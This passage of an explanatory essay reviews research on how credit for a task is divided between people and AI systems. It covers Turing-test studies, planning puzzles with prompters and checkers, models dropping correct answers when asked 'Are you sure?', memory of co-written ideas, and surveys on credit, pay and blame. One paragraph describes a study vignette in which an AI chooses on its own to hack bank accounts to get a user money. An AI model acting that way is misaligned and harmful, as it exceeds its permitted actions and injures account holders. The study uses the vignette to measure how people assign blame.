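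The 50-point gap must come mainly from the systems and the people who set them up, because the two programs should have done about equally well if interrogators had supplied all the apparent humanity themselves. In a later study with 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the same instructions won 59% and ELIZA 17%, so the gap did not depend on the conversations being short.

However, GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on its instructions. It won only 36% of its games when the researchers told it just to convince the interrogator that it was human, and it did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either of the two groups of participants. Jones and Bergen had selected the character after trying five prompts on seven models. Part of the credit for the 73% therefore belongs to whoever wrote the character, although ELIZA's replies also depended on rules that Weizenbaum wrote.

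ELIZA's 23% is also a poor estimate of how often people see understanding in it. Many of those who picked ELIZA did so because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. The study measures whether a system seems human, which is only loosely related to whether it understands anything. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

Riedl and Weidmann's multiple-choice study comes closer to measuring the user's contribution. It found that people differ in their skill at working with AI, which supports a weaker version of Sejnowski's claim, that results depend partly on the user. The study counts against the stronger version, that the model only mirrors the user, because GPT-4o alone did better than the average person alone. Current models also write working programs and solve problems for people who could not have done so themselves, so the ability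 cannot come only from the user.

These two studies scored correct answers or guesses about identity, but neither measured how much of the insight people find in an open-ended conversation is their own. A modern version of Garfinkel's experiment could measure this. Some participants would discuss a problem with a current model, while others would unknowingly receive replies that the same model had written for somebody else. If both groups felt equally well understood, that feeling would be weak evidence about the model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for current models.

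### The AI effect

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real ability because a machine has it. Weizenbaum described this on the first page of his 1966 paper. He wrote that a program may dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains how it works, they think "I could have written that" and move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He hoped his paper would lead readers to move ELIZA to the shelf for curios too.

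Others later named this tendency the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. The usual example is chess, which people had long treated as a test of intellect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many dismissed the victory as brute calculation, which was largely how the machine had won.

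*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* reports that people take a machine's workings into account, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. The paper describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a huge table that stored replies for every likely course of a short conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies in this table could pass Turing's test, but Block denied that this would make it intelligent.

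Block's argument concerns what counts as thinking, whereas a judgment of capability is a prediction about what the machine will be able to do next time. How the machine works matters to that judgment only when it helps to make the prediction. A reader can predict the absurd question about being born in Ohio from ELIZA's rules, so anyone who had been impressed was right to think less of the program after reading them. Learning that Deep Blue worked by searching through millions of positions gives no reason to expect it to lose the next game. Similarly, saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" does not identify any problem it will get wrong.

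## Planning puzzles: whether the model or its prompter found the plan

A user can also help a model by deciding which of its answers to keep. Researchers can measure this help with planning puzzles, because a program can check whether a plan works. From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues used such puzzles to test claims that language models could plan. They concluded that the models mostly could not, and that the people prompting them often compensated for what the models lacked. Newer models have surpassed the scores behind the first conclusion, but the second does not depend on those scores.

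### Stacking blocks

The best-known of these puzzles is Blocksworld. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on top of one another, and the goal is to stack some of them in a given order. A hand can hold one block at a time, and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the red block is on the blue one and the goal is to have blue on red. A valid plan is to lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up blue, and stack it on red. A plan that begins by picking up blue may sound sensible, but it fails at the first step because red is still on top of blue.

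*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested models in three modes. In the autonomous mode, the model reads the rules and the puzzle and writes a plan alone. In the heuristic mode, a conventional planning program starts from the model's plan and repairs it. In the human-in-the-loop mode, a person sees the model's plan before writing their own.

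Models of the GPT-3 generation produced valid plans about 3% of the time in the autonomous mode. The version published later that year under the same title, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, added GPT-4, which averaged about 12%, with large differences between tests. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld puzzles and 14% of puzzles about delivering packages by truck and plane. It solved only 4% of the Blocksworld puzzles when the researchers disguised them by changing the names, so that "pick up" became "attack". Renaming leaves the puzzle unchanged and makes no difference to a conventional planner. Of 50 people who each tried one undisguised puzzle, 39 (78%) solved it.

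In the heuristic mode, every final plan was valid because the planning program only outputs valid plans. The perfect team score is therefore not evidence of the model's ability. The model did save time. In Blocksworld, the program needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 when it started from nothing, and 20.1 when it started from a random plan. GPT-4's plans saved no steps when the names were disguised.

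People gained little from the model's suggestions. In the first study, 18 of 22 people with a suggestion found a valid plan, compared with 17 of 23 without one. A larger study compared 48 people who saw a GPT-4 suggestion with 49 who did not, and found no significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three of the 48 mistook a wrong suggestion for a correct one, and two of them submitted it. Participants given a suggestion could not ask for another, so the studies do not show what happens when someone keeps prompting.

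Automatic feedback helped much more. The researchers took 50 puzzles of each kind that GPT-4 had failed, used a program called VAL to find the errors in each plan, and fed those errors back to GPT-4. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 70% of the delivery puzzles, but only 10% of the disguised ones.

### The prompter who knows the plan

Kambhampati set out his argument about credit in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and revised it in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024). In his view, a language model guesses at a plan by "approximate retrieval", reconstructing plausible text from its training data, rather than working through the problem. Some guesses are right, and when one is wrong, somebody can prompt the model again.

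He proposes asking of any such exchange whether a person or a program prompts the model, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the new prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again.

A prompter who knows the right plan can object to each wrong one and stop when the right one appears. Even if they never give a hint, their reactions determine which guess becomes the model's answer, and they may not realise that they are helping. Kambhampati calls this the Clever Hans effect and assigns the credit and blame for any accuracy "squarely" to the human in the loop. The comparison is close because Hans, the horse, tapped through the numbers in order and his questioner's movement determined where he stopped. If the prompter neither knows the answer nor can check it, nobody is guiding the model towards the right plan, and Kambhampati doubts that the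 exchange is much use.

He also explains why people overlook their own part. Planning requires general knowledge, such as what a wedding involves, and the ability to assemble steps so that none interferes with another. Models were good at supplying the knowledge. People rarely carry out a wedding plan exactly as written, so they can easily overlook the work they do to resolve conflicts between steps, which Collins called repair.

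The argument is most convincing when the prompter already has the plan, because their solo score is then 100% and working with the model cannot improve it. It is less convincing when the prompter could check a plan but could not have found one. The outcome then depends on both the model, which produces the guesses, and the person, who recognizes which one to use, so the person should not get all the credit.

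### How much asking again can add

Suppose a model has a 12% chance of producing a valid plan on each try. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.88^10, or about 28%, so a prompter who recognises a valid plan and allows ten tries will succeed about 72% of the time. A prompter who can't tell good plans from bad has to pick one of the ten blindly, and will succeed 12% of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so the 60-point difference comes from the first prompter's ability to recognise a valid plan.

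This calculation assumes that each try has a 12% chance of success, whatever happened before. That is wrong if some puzzles are harder than others. If the model has a 24% chance on half the puzzles and no chance on the rest, its average is still 12%, but ten tries will solve only about 47% of them. If it always solves the same 12% and never solves the others, asking again adds nothing. Asking again can also do better than independent guessing if the model avoids its earlier mistakes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that never repeats an answer will find the right one after at most three rejections.

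Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how repeated tries affected GPT-4's scores. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds, including the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers, and graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. In one condition, they asked the same question up to 15 times until a checking program accepted an answer. In another, they took the most common of 15 answers. The last column of the table shows the score for repeated tries that the one-try score would imply if the tries were independent.

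| Task | One try | Most common of 15 answers | Checker accepts any of 15 | 15 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 6% | 28% | 54% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 14% | 40% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 42% | 68% | over 99% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 4% | 9% | 46% |

Generating fifteen answers was hardly better than generating one unless something could recognise the right answer. Recognising it added at least 22 points in three of the tasks, though this was far less than would be expected if the answers were independent of one another. GPT-4 seems to have had almost no chance on many of the problems, so even a prompter who knew the answer could not have prompted it to produce that answer. The 72% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how large the effect could be.

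### When the model checks itself

If models could recognise their own correct answers, they would not need a prompter who can. In an earlier study of graph colouring, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 scored 16% in one try and 1% when it criticised and revised its own answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 self-critique runs but accepted none of them. In 39 cases it reported clashes that did not exist and moved on to another answer, and the remaining one counted only because GPT-4 ran out of rounds.

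The score rose to about 40% when an outside program decided when to stop. It changed little whether GPT-4 received a full list of its errors, a bare "try again" or its own faulty criticism. Fifteen separate tries with no feedback did equally well. An experimenter who saw only the revised answers improve might have credited the model with learning from criticism, when the gain came from more guesses and a reliable way to pick one.

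The Blocksworld results partly contradict this. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's self-criticism raised its score from 40% to 55%. An outside checker that reported only whether the plan worked raised it to 60%, and one that also identified the first mistake raised it to 87%. Asking GPT-4 15 times without feedback gave 68%. GPT-4 does seem to have used the content of the feedback here, although Stechly and colleagues stress how little it mattered across their tasks. GPT-4 therefore shares credit for the 87% with the checker, which showed it where its plans went wrong so that it could revise them.

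### "Are you sure?"

The most natural way to ask again, "Are you sure?", gives the model no information about the problem but can lower its accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked GPT-3.5 this after every answer on a test of common misconceptions, and accuracy fell from about 70% to 45% after one round. GPT-3.5 began every reply to the challenge with an apology. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, accuracy rose from 69% to 74% over ten rounds.

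The effect persists, but it now varies greatly between models. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged every answer. After "Are you sure?", OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, from 131 to 132, but it dropped to 49 when the challenge was "You are wrong!"

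*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when a challenge helps. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). GPT-5.2 corrected 6 of its 67 wrong answers and abandoned 72 of its 133 right ones, so its threshold was about 14%. Its accuracy was 66.5%, well above that, and the challenge made it less accurate. Gemini's threshold was about 95% and its accuracy was 84.5%, so the challenge helped. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones without correcting wrong ones.

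In all these experiments, the researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike. A person who knows the answers will probably ask "Are you sure?" mainly when the model is wrong. If someone had challenged only GPT-5.2's wrong answers, and it had responded to them in the same way, it would have kept its 133 right answers and gained 6, for a total of 139. It scored 67 when the researchers challenged every answer. The 72-answer difference would come entirely from the prompter knowing when to ask, but a transcript would show no hint because the question is worded the same in both cases.

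### When a program does the selecting

One reply to Kambhampati is that using a program to pick out a valid plan from the model's attempts need not be cheating, because the program can be part of the system. It is given the rules of the puzzle but not the plan, and it works the same way for every user. A company that needs valid delivery schedules has no reason, apart from cost, to care whether the model found one on its first try or its ninth.

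Kambhampati agrees and recommends this pairing of model and checker, which he calls "LLM-Modulo", but he objects to the word "autonomous". The ability then belongs to the model and checker together, and people can rely on it only where a checker exists, as it does for Blocksworld but not for planning a wedding.

Another reply is that checking is often easier than finding. Anyone can verify a graph colouring by looking at each link, while finding a valid colouring may require a long search. A person who can only check may therefore gain a great deal from a model that guesses well, just as people gain from picking out promising attempts at a mathematical proof. Some researchers also expected models to correct themselves for this reason. Kambhampati answered that the difficulty of solving or checking a problem matters only to a system that actually solves or checks it, and that a model retrieving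 plausible text does neither. GPT-4's results on graph colouring support him, but they do not show whether he is right about later models.

### The same puzzles without a prompter

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave it the same 600 Blocksworld puzzles. It solved 97.8% on the first try. GPT-4 had solved 34% of the puzzles, and 78% of people had solved the one they were given. o1-preview also solved 52.8% of the disguised puzzles, while earlier models had solved a few per cent at best.

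o1-preview still struggled with longer problems. On 110 puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved about 24% alone and 98% when paired with an automatic checker. When the researchers made 100 puzzles impossible, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54.

Models have since improved on much harder tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. The prompt contained the rules, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. The prompt's writer deserves some credit for the overall score, but the prompt could not have pointed a model to the right plan for any particular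 task.

| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | Tasks solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, but it needed vastly more computing power. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before the disguise. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

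The claim that language models cannot plan alone is therefore out of date. Kambhampati's deeper claim was that they retrieve plans rather than reason their way to them. His group had used disguised names to distinguish retrieval from reasoning, and by that test retrieval no longer explains most of the best model's success. His methodological point has held up better. The new scores are convincing because the researchers allowed one attempt, let nobody respond to it and used a checker that rejected plausible but invalid plans. GPT-4 had failed under similar conditions, but the newer models succeeded with nobody able to cue them, as the dog Rico had.

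Scores achieved with outside help can hide large differences between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two recent models on four sets of planning problems, alone and with a conventional planner. Alone, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 98% and GPT-5.4 about 28%. With the planner, both averaged about 98%. The solo figures are less certain than those from VAL because another language model did the grading, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 plans varied by several points between runs. GPT-5.4's solo score also looks surprisingly low beside GPT-5's results on harder tasks, so the test settings may explain part of the gap.

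A prompter who knows the answer can now add little on the original Blocksworld puzzles, because a model that succeeds 97.8% of the time leaves only 2.2 points to gain. On the longer puzzles that o1-preview solved 24% of the time, ten independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success by almost 70 points. Prompters can therefore contribute most on tasks that a model solves only occasionally, which are also the tasks where a success is most impressive and people have most reason to keep trying. If they share only the attempt that worked, readers can't tell whether the model nearly always succeeds or succeeds one time in eight.

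## Co-written text: what writers remember and what onlookers credit

No program can check whose idea a paragraph was. The writer seems the best witness, having seen every exchange with the AI system, so journals and courts ask writers to declare which parts came from AI, sometimes months after the work. Readers, employers and colleagues then decide how much credit the writer deserves, often knowing only that AI was involved. Writers and these onlookers both make mistakes, many of which give the AI too little credit.

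### What writers remember after a week

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested the memory of 184 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant entered five ideas, in a few keywords each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with the ideas alone for half the problems and had to take them from a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for the other half. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again working alone on some and using the chatbot for others. Some items therefore combined the participant's work with the chatbot's. For example, one participant took the words "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot, then wrote their own sentence about tough buildings and roads.

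About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, all without the keywords. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
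|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Participants who had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, attributing 36% of their own ideas to AI support when the chatbot had written the sentence.

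To explain why the mixed items were so hard, Zindulka and colleagues draw on a theory of memory in which people work out where something came from using whatever details they retain, such as how it looked or how much thought it took. A bare idea leaves fewer of these details than a sentence does, and putting the idea into one's own words may make it feel like one's own. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that participants assumed whoever wrote the sentence had the idea. That assumption is right for both kinds of unmixed item and wrong for both kinds of mixed item. If participants relied on it, the 79.3% for items made entirely with AI partly reflects lucky guesses. The researchers recommend using AI consistently throughout a piece of work, but this might improve people's answers without improving their memory.

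A statistical model that separates remembering from guessing supports the same conclusion. It estimates that participants remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to claim ideas as their own and attribute sentences to the AI.

For ideas, these mistakes leave the chatbot with too little credit. At the rates in the table, a writer with ten ideas of each kind would claim about 8 of the chatbot's 20 ideas and credit the chatbot with about 4 of their own 20. The writer would then remember about 16 ideas as the chatbot's, when it had supplied 20. For sentences, the two mistakes almost exactly cancel out, at about 3 each way.

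Asking writers how sure they are would not catch the errors. Participants were almost as confident about the mixed items as about the others, and on the mixed items their confidence barely predicted whether they were right about whose idea it was. They also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Switching between two ways of working 40 times in one sitting probably makes them harder to tell apart than they are in ordinary work, where writers can normally also look back at their chats. The answer "with AI support" also covers many degrees of help. A participant who steered the chatbot towards an idea they already had in mind would be only slightly wrong to answer "on my own". The experiment measures how well people remember getting help, which is only a rough guide to how much of the thinking the chatbot did.

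### Tracing a requirement to the turn it came from

A saved conversation removes the need to rely on writers' memories. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, which uses the log to work out who shaped the goal of a task as well as who carried it out. The paper gives the example of a student who types every word of an essay after a chatbot has proposed its central argument, so that software that looks for AI-written text would find nothing.

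CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a list of requirements, each small enough to check separately. For a one-day Manhattan itinerary, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model splits every message into single actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It lists the requirements and records which action created, revised or deleted each one. It then judges which earlier actions influenced each requirement, directly or indirectly. A user's request for the rest stop is a direct influence. If a chatbot's draft with six hours of afternoon walking prompted that request, the draft is an indirect influence.

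Each of these judgments becomes a score, I(a → r), for the influence of action *a* on requirement *r*. A participant's contribution to a requirement in a given role is the sum of I(a → r) over all the actions they took in that role. The program then adds these sums across requirements to get each participant's share of the whole goal.

The researchers ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 96–99% of the work of carrying out goals but 11–26% of the work of shaping them. They contributed more to the details than to shaping the goals, introducing 33% of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A user who remembers setting the direction is therefore usually right, but may overlook that the model made a third or more of the smaller decisions.

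CoTrace finds where a requirement entered the conversation, but it does not show what would have happened without the model. The user might have thought of the rest stop a minute later. The shares also depend on how the user behaves. In simulated conversations, with models playing both parts, the assistants created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the researchers encouraged the simulated user to be vague. The assistants were the same models in both conditions, so a large share does not indicate a more capable model. Conversations that produced more requirements did not lead to better work either (the correlation was −0.002).

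Ten people also used CoTrace to look at their own work. Each planned a trip with a chatbot, rated both parties' contributions on a five-point scale, studied CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and then rated the contributions again. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the task by 1.8 points and raised the chatbot's by 0.5. Nine noticed things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

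Participants' ratings of who had shaped the goal moved slightly the other way, up by 0.2 for themselves and down by 0.4 for the chatbot, so the analysis did not simply shift credit to the AI. All ten participants used AI frequently. The display included numerical scores, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards them. Showing some participants scores from someone else's conversation would help measure this effect.

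Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants then used CoTrace to review two students' chats about an assignment. They broadly agreed on how the students had used the AI but disagreed about what a student may delegate, so one gave the first student's work a score of 0 and the other left it at 100.

### The same contribution from a colleague and from an AI

Onlookers rarely have a log of how a text was written, so experimenters usually tell them who did what and ask how much credit each party deserves. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Each imagined writing something for work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 participants and a colleague for the other 78. For each of 18 situations, participants chose the form of authorship they thought was right.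 The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

| What the partner did | AI partner | Colleague | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
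| Turned notes into coherent writing | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 | Yes |
| Wrote all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

Participants gave the AI less credit than they gave a colleague for most contributions. They considered a colleague who wrote half the text nearly an equal author, but an AI that did the same a secondary author. They considered a colleague who wrote everything the sole author, but kept some credit for themselves when an AI wrote everything. The analyst's bus report most resembles the task of turning notes into coherent writing, for which participants considered either an AI or a colleague roughly an equal author.

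The averages are fairly rough. Two questions with nearly the same wording described a partner who writes the full text on request, and the AI averaged 2.05 on one and 1.85 on the other. The survey also asked participants about their own imagined work, which may have made them generous to themselves, as spouses are when dividing credit for housework. Even the colleague who wrote half the text received slightly less than equal credit.

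Participants gave several reasons for crediting the AI less: somebody has to answer for the published text, writing takes a person effort, and the AI is a tool. One compared it to a typewriter, which nobody pays. Others mentioned the work of prompting, which may reflect a real difference in contribution. An AI that writes on request needs somebody to make the request and check the result, perhaps more than a colleague would. When the AI wrote a complete text unasked, its average rose to 2.48 and no longer differed significantly from the colleague's. Some of the apparent under-crediting may therefore accurately reflect who did what.

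A lower authorship score does not imply a lower estimate of what the AI can do. The survey told participants exactly what the AI had written, which in some cases was the entire text. Someone who calls the AI the primary author rather than the sole author does not think it wrote any less. Scientific journals make a similar distinction when they refuse to list AI systems as authors because an author must be accountable for the work.

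### Credit and pay for people who use AI

Other experiments measure how using AI changes the credit a person receives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had either written the post unaided, prompted a standard chatbot to write it, or used a personalised model further trained on Robin's past writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

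In the United States, Robin got about 25 points less credit for a useful post written with the standard chatbot than for one written unaided. The gap was about 19 points in Britain and 12 in China. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore. Robin got 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one in Britain, the United States and Singapore. The 5-point gain in China was not significant. In the three countries with usable data, credit for using the personalised model was not significantly below credit for writing unaided.

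Using AI did not reduce the blame for a harmful post in any of those three countries, and in Britain it added 11 to 13 points, so Robin had much more to lose than to gain by using the chatbot. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Robin skims the post just as quickly in every version, so the extra credit for using a personalised model must come from Robin's earlier writing. It is reasonable to credit Robin for that writing, but most of the fluency of a model with extra training on one person's blog still comes from text by other people. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar effect among 774 British participants, who gave artists more credit for the same paintings when they believed the AI system behind them had been personalised.

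Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so the points that Robin lost might have gone to the chatbot, its developers, the writers of its training text or nobody. They also collected the answers in mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and attitudes may have changed since.

Losing credit can also mean losing money. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Jin Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 3,846 participants. In the first, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for a job that would take about an hour. They offered an average of $47, or $33 if the designer would use AI. In a later experiment, participants offered $49 to a designer working alone, $35 to one using AI and $54 to one working with another designer. The paper concludes that people penalise the use of AI in particular, not help in general. The $54 offer is weaker evidence for this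 than it looks, because participants may have thought the fee had to pay both designers.

The best evidence comes from experiments with real payments. The researchers hired people to write social media posts advertising a coffee maker and selected four posts of similar length and quality, two of them written with AI. They then randomly labeled two of the four writers as having used AI, so the labels were unrelated to the posts themselves. Another 140 participants divided a one-dollar bonus among the writers, giving a total of 35 cents to the two with the AI label and 65 cents to the other two. In another experiment, 505 participants each saw one post and could award its writer up to $5. They gave an average of $2.28 if they believed the writer had used AI and $3.27 if they had heard nothing about AI.

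Participants seem to have offered designers who used AI less money partly because they thought those designers deserved less credit. Those who gave less credit also offered less money. However, participants answered the credit questions after setting the fee, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

It is harder to tell what these participants thought of the AI. An employer might pay the designer less because they believe the AI did nearly everything, or because they suspect that AI makes the work worse. One of the experiments suggests that the first reason is common. When participants imagined that their employees had become slightly more productive, 79% wanted to raise their pay. In a second group, who were told that new AI tools were the main cause, only 52% did. This group had been told that the AI was useful, and they treated that as a reason to reward people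 less.

### Blame for a joint mistake

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people held a human more responsible for a team's harmful error when the other team member was an AI than when it was a second person. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a damaging error, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. The difference in responsibility assigned to the human was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

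Participants held the human member of a team more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human member. In the first experiment, they took an average of 48 points of responsibility for themselves with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The effect was best explained by people seeing the AI as having little autonomy. Whether they thought it had a mind did not explain it. All four experiments involved processing loans at a bank, and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, so the finding needs to be replicated in other settings.

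People assign an AI a larger causal role when they know that it made the decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described to participants an AI system that obtained money for a user by hacking into bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made little further difference.

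These results are compatible with the bank experiments if people assume, unless told otherwise, that the human was in charge. That assumption was safe with earlier software but is less safe with systems that choose many of their own steps, and people who keep making it will overlook decisions the AI made.

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that had done exactly the same thing, so autonomy is not the whole explanation. Adding the system's developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI. When they split the AI into a language model and a component that carried out actions, participants saw the acting component as the greater cause.

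The same study offers a rare comparison between responsibility and contribution. Participants rated how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two ratings did not differ significantly, yet participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. A low blame score for an AI is therefore poor evidence that people think it did little.

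Earlier studies differ on whether people blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite findings that people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, that they blamed a robot less than a person for the same farming decision, and that blame differed little in health care.

### Tool or artist

How people describe an AI system can also change how they divide credit. In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait, for $432,500, having expected about $10,000. In its publicity, Christie's said the picture was "not the product of a human mind". The image came from a system that had learned from Renaissance paintings, and a Parisian collective called Obvious had chosen, printed and marketed it. Obvious received all the money, though it had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, with only light changes.

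Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used this case to test whether the way an AI system is described changes whom people hold responsible. Some participants read about an artist who used an imaginary AI system as a tool, while others read about the system as an AI artist that seemed to act for itself. Describing the system as an artist led participants to hold it and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible for the work, and the human artist less responsible. It also led them to assign the technologist a larger share, and the artist a smaller share, of $400,000 in awards or fines divided among the humans involved.

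Describing the AI as an agent therefore made the person using the system seem less important and the person who built it seem more important. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in what the AI appeared to do as well as in how humanlike it sounded. Some participants may have reasonably inferred who deserved credit from the claim that the system acted independently. Readers of the publicity for *Edmond de Belamy* could have made the same inference, but they would have been wrong.

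### From credit to ability

Misplaced credit made Clever Hans and ELIZA seem more capable than they were, but with co-written text it often makes the AI seem less capable. A writer who mistakes eight of the chatbot's ideas for their own, and credits it with only four of theirs, will think it a poorer source of ideas than it was. Someone who assumes that the human in a team made the decisions will miss the ones the AI made. By contrast, an auction house that presents a program as an artist makes the program seem more capable than it is.

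The size of these effects on estimates of ability is unknown, because the experiments on credit, pay and blame did not collect such estimates. An experimenter could show people a co-written report, ask them to predict how good a report the writer and the model would each produce alone, and then have each produce one. The difference between the predictions and the results would measure the error. The experiment would also show whether people who give the AI little credit think less of its abilities or only think that authorship and pay are for humans.

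Penalties for using AI can also distort these judgments by giving people a reason to hide their use of it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to tell their colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. Each journalist knew about their own use of AI but saw only their colleagues' finished articles. A journalist who assumed those articles were written without AI would overrate their colleagues and underrate the AI, even if they tried to assign credit fairly.

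## Developers and test takers: estimates of what AI help achieved

Some claims about AI help are easier to check than claims about who came up with a sentence. If a programmer says an AI tool saved an hour, or a test taker says a chatbot helped them get 17 of 20 questions right, researchers can check the claim with a clock or an answer key. Those who have done so found that people often overestimated their gains, and that using the tools did little to correct their estimates.

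### Experienced programmers and the tools of early 2025

The best-known check comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

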